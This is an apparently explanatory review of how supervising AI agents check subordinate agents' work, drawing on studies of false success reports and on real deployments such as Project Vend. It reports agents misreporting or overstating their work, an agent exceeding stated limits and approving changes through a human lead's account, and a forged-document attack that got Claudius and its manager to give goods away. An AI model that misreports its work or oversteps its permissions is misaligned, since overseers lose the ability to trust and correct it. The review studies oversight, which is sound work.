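*StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer, does not show the checker the worker's account of what it did. When the worker tries to finish, the checker, a separate agent, starts with only the original instruction and read-only access to the machine. It must find the requested file or record itself, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the worker created. If it finds a gap, the worker gets up to three rounds to fix it.

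Withholding the worker's log from the supervisor keeps the worker's account from biasing the review, but it also hides any eligibility check the worker skipped. The supervisor could therefore inspect the state first and read the log afterwards.

### What checking costs

*Argus* used 1.41 times as many tokens as the Copilot baseline, but only about 7 percent more per solved task because it solved more tasks. Reviewed tasks took 2.75 times the input tokens and 1.80 times the working time of self-certified ones. The review itself accounts for only part of this difference, since the system sent harder tasks to the reviewer.

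Checks run by ordinary software should need far fewer tokens. In the refund case, four database queries could run without a model, and the supervisor would have to read only the ones that fail. The delay is the larger problem there, because the job stays open overnight. EvidenceNet also repeats checks that a change could not have affected, because it treats all earlier evidence as stale after any successful change. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the cost or the delay. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* notes that saving a durable record for every item would require batching or a different data store in production.

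Human attention is even scarcer. *The Responsibility Vacuum* argues that when people must approve more changes than they can examine, adding automated checks makes them look at the code less, because a green tick is quicker to read. This argument about organisations is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

### Real evidence about the wrong thing

A supervisor can open the ledger but read the wrong entry, such as another customer's or last week's entry for the right customer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by preparing nine sets of genuine router records for each of five conditions. A baseline judged only whether the records' content satisfied the task.

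| Records | Did the network work? | Accepted on content alone | Accepted by EvidenceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and current | Yes | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| From the wrong router | Yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Swapped for another record | Yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected before a fault | No | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected after the fault | No | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The baseline wrongly accepted nine broken networks based on old records. In the wrong-router and swapped-record cases, the network was working, so accepting it did no harm, but the records didn't justify the decision. The gate made the same decisions with its language model removed.

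The researchers then altered other sets of records in four ways that the gate's rules didn't cover, such as presenting a monitoring summary as raw output from a router. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24 altered sets on each of three separate readings. A simple program rejected all 24, but the researchers had written it for those four kinds of defect. If the builders can state a fault precisely, a rule is the better tool. Whether a model would help with faults that nobody anticipated remains untested.

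Software can also tie evidence to a specific version of the work. *Game-Creation-Agents* (2026), a system that produces video games, releases a game only if the identity of the verification run matches. When *Argus* designed a chip, it attached the reviewer's certificate to a fingerprint of the design files. In another *Argus* project, a finished paper was still marked "blocked" because the stored verdict was out of date.

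Evidence attached to the right version can still concern the wrong object. In *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026), the software running the agent checks that a generated map is a meaningful image. A map of the wrong place passes, and only the experiment's outside check, which tests for the map the task called for, catches it. For refunds, the query therefore has to start from the order number in the customer's request, not one that the subordinate supplies.

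### Tasks without a cheap check

For some work, the only conclusive check is slow, expensive or unavailable. *Argus* ran a project that generated structures for a class of porous materials and tested them with an outside chemistry program. Its structures passed 61.4 percent of the time, compared with 60.0 percent for a published method with the same computing budget. But the system also used that program's criteria to choose among candidates, so it was selecting structures for the same test used to score them. It ran none of the heavier physical calculations that would show whether the structures are stable.

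One remedy is to record what nobody checked. The chip's certificate lists its exclusions, including power use, manufacturing rules and tests on real silicon. The list shows the next agent, or a person, where to look, though it doesn't make the unchecked part safer.

### Evidence that nobody asks for

A supervisor that has a ledger tool may not use it. EvidenceNet and *StateAct* avoid this problem by starting the check automatically. *StateGate* (2026) does the same for long chains of work. It keeps the official record of progress out of the agent's reach and counts the files on disk before the next stage can begin. The count shows that the agent produced something, but not that the contents are right.

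The triggers for result review can miss errors in short tasks. A refund that takes six tool calls and two minutes falls below both activity thresholds that Sun's group set, so unless the agent was working from a plan, it could falsely report success without a result review.

Failing to collect evidence is probably a smaller problem than failing to use it, however. Sun and colleagues traced the errors of three models searching code for requirements missing from its documentation. In 9 to 12 percent of cases, the model had never opened the necessary file. In 74 to 81 percent, it had seen the relevant code but failed to draw the right conclusion. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, agents had read back the system's state before 20 of their 21 false reports of success, which is a reason to let software make the final comparison wherever a rule can express it.

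## Reports from agents in real use

How much a supervisor needs its own evidence depends partly on how often its subordinates' reports are wrong. In Advani's benchmark data, about 6 percent of runs ended with the agent confidently but falsely claiming success. The benchmark used simulated customers, though, and may be a poor guide to ordinary work. Logs of programmers' everyday sessions are closer to ordinary work, and a few small businesses have tried having one agent manage another.

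### How often the reports are wrong

Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of logs from programmers who agreed to publish their conversations with coding agents. They took at most one report from each session and kept 435 reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the log of the work before it, and another verified the result. A claim counted as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it went beyond what the log supported. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

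Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. The rate per claim was lower, about one in five, judging from the error rates the group published for its detectors.

The 37 percent isn't comparable with Advani's 6 percent because it includes reports that misstate the number of new files even if the work is fine, whereas Advani counted only runs that had failed. The 37 percent also leaves out claims that couldn't be confirmed or refuted from the log. The programmers were early adopters working on public code, so companies with private code may see a different rate.

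Yang's group used their other collection, in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had conceded, to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories. Some claims fit two categories, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests had passed, but it had pushed the work to the wrong repository |
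| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for a silent audio player without isolating it as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check described an older version |

Most of these agents had done real work. In one session, a user reported that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added calls to a setup routine and reported that the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reread the routine only after the user objected, and found that it discarded every table-creation command because each one began with a comment. A supervisor that checked only whether the agent had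 edited the files would have found the edits as reported. It would have needed to restart the server or read the routine closely to find the fault.

These categories cover what a report claims, but a supervisor can also be misled by what the report omits. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) proposes a way to measure this. It poses questions about the state of a task at successive checkpoints and compares how well they can be answered from the report and from the execution record. It also compares the instructions that follow from the report alone with those that follow once the missing facts are added.

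### What false reports cost, and who notices

Yang's group traced what happened after the user's challenge in 286 cases. Sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes, so a few long disputes raise the averages. These times exclude the user's reading, testing and writing. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40 percent of their messages in these cases, versus 18 percent in other sessions, though broken software would have annoyed them even if the agent had reported honestly.

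The disputed claims came from a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). Tang, Chen and colleagues searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories for episodes in which a programmer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A language model extracted the episodes, and human reviewers judged 93 percent of a sample of 200 to be genuine. In 22.58 percent of the 16,118 episodes, the agent misreported its own work. Only breaking an explicit instruction and misreading the request were more common.

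Misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. Episodes of all kinds became rarer per user message over that period, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent. Part of the growth in share may have occurred because command-line sessions became more common, and misreporting made up 27 percent of episodes in those sessions, compared with 20 percent in editor sessions. The growth wasn't statistically significant within either type of session alone.

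Of the 1,504 episodes whose logs record how the problem ended, the agent fixed it after the user pushed back in 91.49 percent and without pushback in 2.99 percent, or about 45 episodes. The programmer took over in the rest. The 2.99 percent doesn't measure how often agents correct themselves, because a mistake that an agent fixed before anyone objected would seldom be recorded as an episode.

Agents corrected themselves more often when the problem was a malformed command or a wrong file path, doing so in about 20 percent of the episodes with a known ending. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the error messages that such mistakes produce. An agent whose code runs but does the wrong thing gets no such message.

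Yang's group studied reports to human users, and Tang's group merged subordinate agents' output into the turns of the agent that called them, so neither study shows how a supervisor agent handles a false report.

### Checking each claim against the log

Yang's group also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to check a report before anyone acts on it. The model lists the checkable claims in the report, compares each one with the log and gives a verdict with the supporting excerpts. Its instructions draw on the four categories, so it separately checks what the agent observed, which version the evidence concerns, how much of the task is complete and whether evidence supports any stated cause.

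For comparison, the same model received the same reports and logs with only the request "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims. The next table restates the published results as error rates.

| Method | Unfaithful claims it missed | Faithful claims it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| Same model, bare request | 40.3% | 4.2% |

FaithDetector scored 93.06 percent on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, while the bare request scored 80.42 percent. The share of false claims among those that get through is more useful to a supervisor. That share was about 20 percent before any check, about 10 percent with the bare request, and about 3 percent with FaithDetector.

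Both methods had the log, so the experiment doesn't show how much the log itself helps. The gain comes from how the model used it, which agrees with Mohammadi's finding that a judge uses a log better when it has to check each step against a rule. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the saved code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the difference, while the model with the bare request found nothing clearly wrong.

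The researchers also judged the claims from the logs, so the 13 percent measures disagreement with the log rather than with what actually happened. A report that a refund had succeeded would probably still count as faithful if the refund failed overnight. The same group wrote the categories, labelled the claims and built the detector, which may also make the result look better than it is. FaithDetector was sometimes too strict. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, even though the command had succeeded and normally creates that file.

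### A shopkeeper and its manager

The best-documented case of one agent managing another outside a laboratory test comes from a small shop. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents by letting them run real businesses, put a Claude model in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, chose products, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The shop lost money in its first months, partly because employees talked Claudius into discounts and giveaways.

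In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in a shared Slack channel. Seymour's rules required that it approve every financial decision.

After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of a customer but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the whole price of an item. Anthropic concluded that Seymour may even have been a hindrance, and that the shop may have made money in spite of it.

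Seymour may have judged well despite approving 89 percent of requests, since Claudius may have asked mostly for exceptions that customers deserved. Anthropic doesn't report how many were deserved, so we can't calculate Seymour's false-acceptance rate. The rise in refunds is a raw count, and may partly reflect the business adding machines and customers. That growth makes the fall in discounts more striking, but having to ask permission might have discouraged Claudius from offering some discounts even if Seymour had approved every request.

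Axel Backlund, one of Andon's founders, described the approvals in Latent Space's interview *Reality*. Seymour would start out strict about profit margins. Claudius would answer that a customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Seymour would agree to an exception. After more discussion, the two usually ended up agreeing.

In exchanges like this, the agent that wanted the exception also made the case for it. The tool Anthropic describes for Seymour was for setting targets, and a target can't show whether a customer's story is true. A purchase history might have helped, and Anthropic had given Claudius a customer database. But Lukas Petersson, the other founder, suspects a different cause. He thinks both agents remained helpful assistants underneath, whatever their instructions, and that hours of conversation filled their working text with each other's messages. If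 he is right, a purchase history would have made less difference.

Anthropic's explanation is that Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. In Banu's formula, this correlation between worker and reviewer makes a second check less useful. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. Seymour's reply named two wholesale suppliers and a price range, so it had some research, but only about prices. Seymour cancelled the plan after another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

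According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes in this phase, which didn't involve Seymour, was instructing Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its product research tools before quoting them to customers who asked for new products. Claudius had previously offered low prices and optimistic delivery dates without checking. After the change, its prices were higher and its delivery times longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic also let Claudius always see what it had paid for items in stock, to make selling at a loss less likely. Both changes gave the agent doing the work outside evidence before it made an offer.

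### The newspaper trial

In November 2025 Anthropic and Andon installed a similar machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* and let reporters try to break it. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked it, wrote an account that *To Vima* republished. The machine had no sensors, so the agents depended on people to log what was inside.

At first, Claudius ran on an older model and worked alone. It set every price to zero after a reporter cited a made-up company rule, and it had soon lost more than $1,000. After a week, Anthropic brought in a newer model and Seymour. Seymour ended the free offers, and for a while Claudius refused discounts and special orders.

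Then a reporter, Katherine Long, gave Claudius a document that described the business as a company with a duty to bring fun to the newsroom. She also gave it invented board minutes that named colleagues as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended all for-profit sales and Seymour's power to approve decisions. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, which accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything was free again.

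Claudius believed a forgery and reported it in good faith, but Seymour was in the same position as if Claudius had lied. Seymour couldn't tell from the statement "The board has suspended sales" whether a board had ever met, and more conversation with Claudius couldn't settle the question. Asking Andon Labs, which had set up both agents, probably would have settled it.

Access to someone who knew the truth might still not have been enough. Anthropic and Andon suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals because its context window had filled up with instructions and conversation. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer safeguards than the one it offers to the public. In Anthropic's own office, Claudius had accepted claims backed by much weaker evidence than a forged document. Petersson recalled that during a vote on the manager's name, one employee convinced Claudius that every Apple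 employee had backed his suggestion, which added 164,000 votes.

### Why the shop improved

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of weekly results, which shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. One of Seymour's published messages sets a revenue target for the third quarter, so Seymour was probably in charge for some time before the profits became steady. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model the shop used in this phase, at the end of September, just before the steady profits began.

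The manager's effect, good or bad, is hard to judge because so much else changed at the same time. The shop moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius got new instructions, the customer database, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering. Another agent, Clothius, took over custom clothing and other merchandise. Anthropic considers Clothius a more successful addition than Seymour, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. Anthropic also notes that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have reduced discounts under any manager.

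Anthropic reports no period when the shop ran with the same model and tools but without Seymour. The evidence also comes from only one business with one manager, and the customers enjoyed tricking it. The evidence is therefore anecdotal, though it is more credible because Anthropic had little reason to advertise that its own model made a poor manager.

By the time of the interview with Andon's founders, Seymour had taken on new projects, and Claudius handled everyday requests. Backlund said that Claudius, running on a newer model, rarely quoted prices that were too low, so it needed less supervision. Coordination was still imperfect. Seymour once told Claudius to let Seymour handle a purchase, but Claudius had already started the checkout and reported the completed order just after Seymour's message appeared.

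### Other agents in charge

Andon has since opened a shop and a café run by agents. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes each as having a lead agent, with subordinates for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. The article doesn't explain how the lead agent checks their work, but it describes a trial at *Fortune* magazine that shows why checks might be needed. An Andon agent called Vendo took orders from about 25 journalists at once, lost track of several, and noted that it had obtained items when it had not. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time. A lead agent that relied on Vendo's notes would have thought the job was finished, but it could have found the error by checking the supplier's order records.

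At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna has people among its subordinates. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card to run the shop. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. It answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". After four months the business was down $62,000.

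Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, the AI manager, eventually dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder. Missing evidence can't explain the delay, because Luna had been responding to the late arrivals all along without applying its own rule.

Abdo and Brom (2026) give a more systematic record from programming in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*. They analysed the logs of nine pieces of work in seven of their own projects, which produced software, books and a research paper, among other things. A managing agent gave each task to a fresh subordinate with a list of the files it could change. Before each round of work, the manager recorded the path, size and modification time of every file in the project's output folder. After each block of tasks, it took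 a new inventory and looked for changes that no task had declared. If it found one, it was instructed to stop.

The inventory describes the files themselves, so a subordinate can't hide an extra change by leaving it out of its report. In 247 checks, the manager recorded undeclared changes 11 times. Most came from requests the researchers made during the work or from other software on the machine. Only one was an undeclared change by a subordinate.

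The manager stopped work in only 4 of the 11 cases in which the rule required it. Abdo and Brom also found undeclared changes that it had recorded as clean or included in a new starting inventory. The manager ran the check, judged the result and decided whether the rule applied, and nothing outside it enforced the rule. Abdo and Brom cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which agents exceeded limits stated only in their instructions, in one case reaching 67 rounds against a limit of 30. Comparing two file lists needs no language model, so ordinary software could do it and halt the work.

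Even a perfect inventory would show only which files changed. To check the quality of the plans, the workflow used a separate reviewing agent that could read files but not edit them and worked from a fixed list of defects for each stage. In the four projects with surviving reviewer reports, its first review of each document found a problem serious enough to block 15 of 20 documents. Without an independent judgement of those documents, it is unclear whether the reviewer was careful or fussy.

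Approval records can also mislead. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study at a financial technology startup that had begun to require someone other than the author to approve each change to its main code. Of the 263 changes that followed, 71 had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. The approval log was genuine, and the author of the change did not write it, but it showed the lead's name on all 71.
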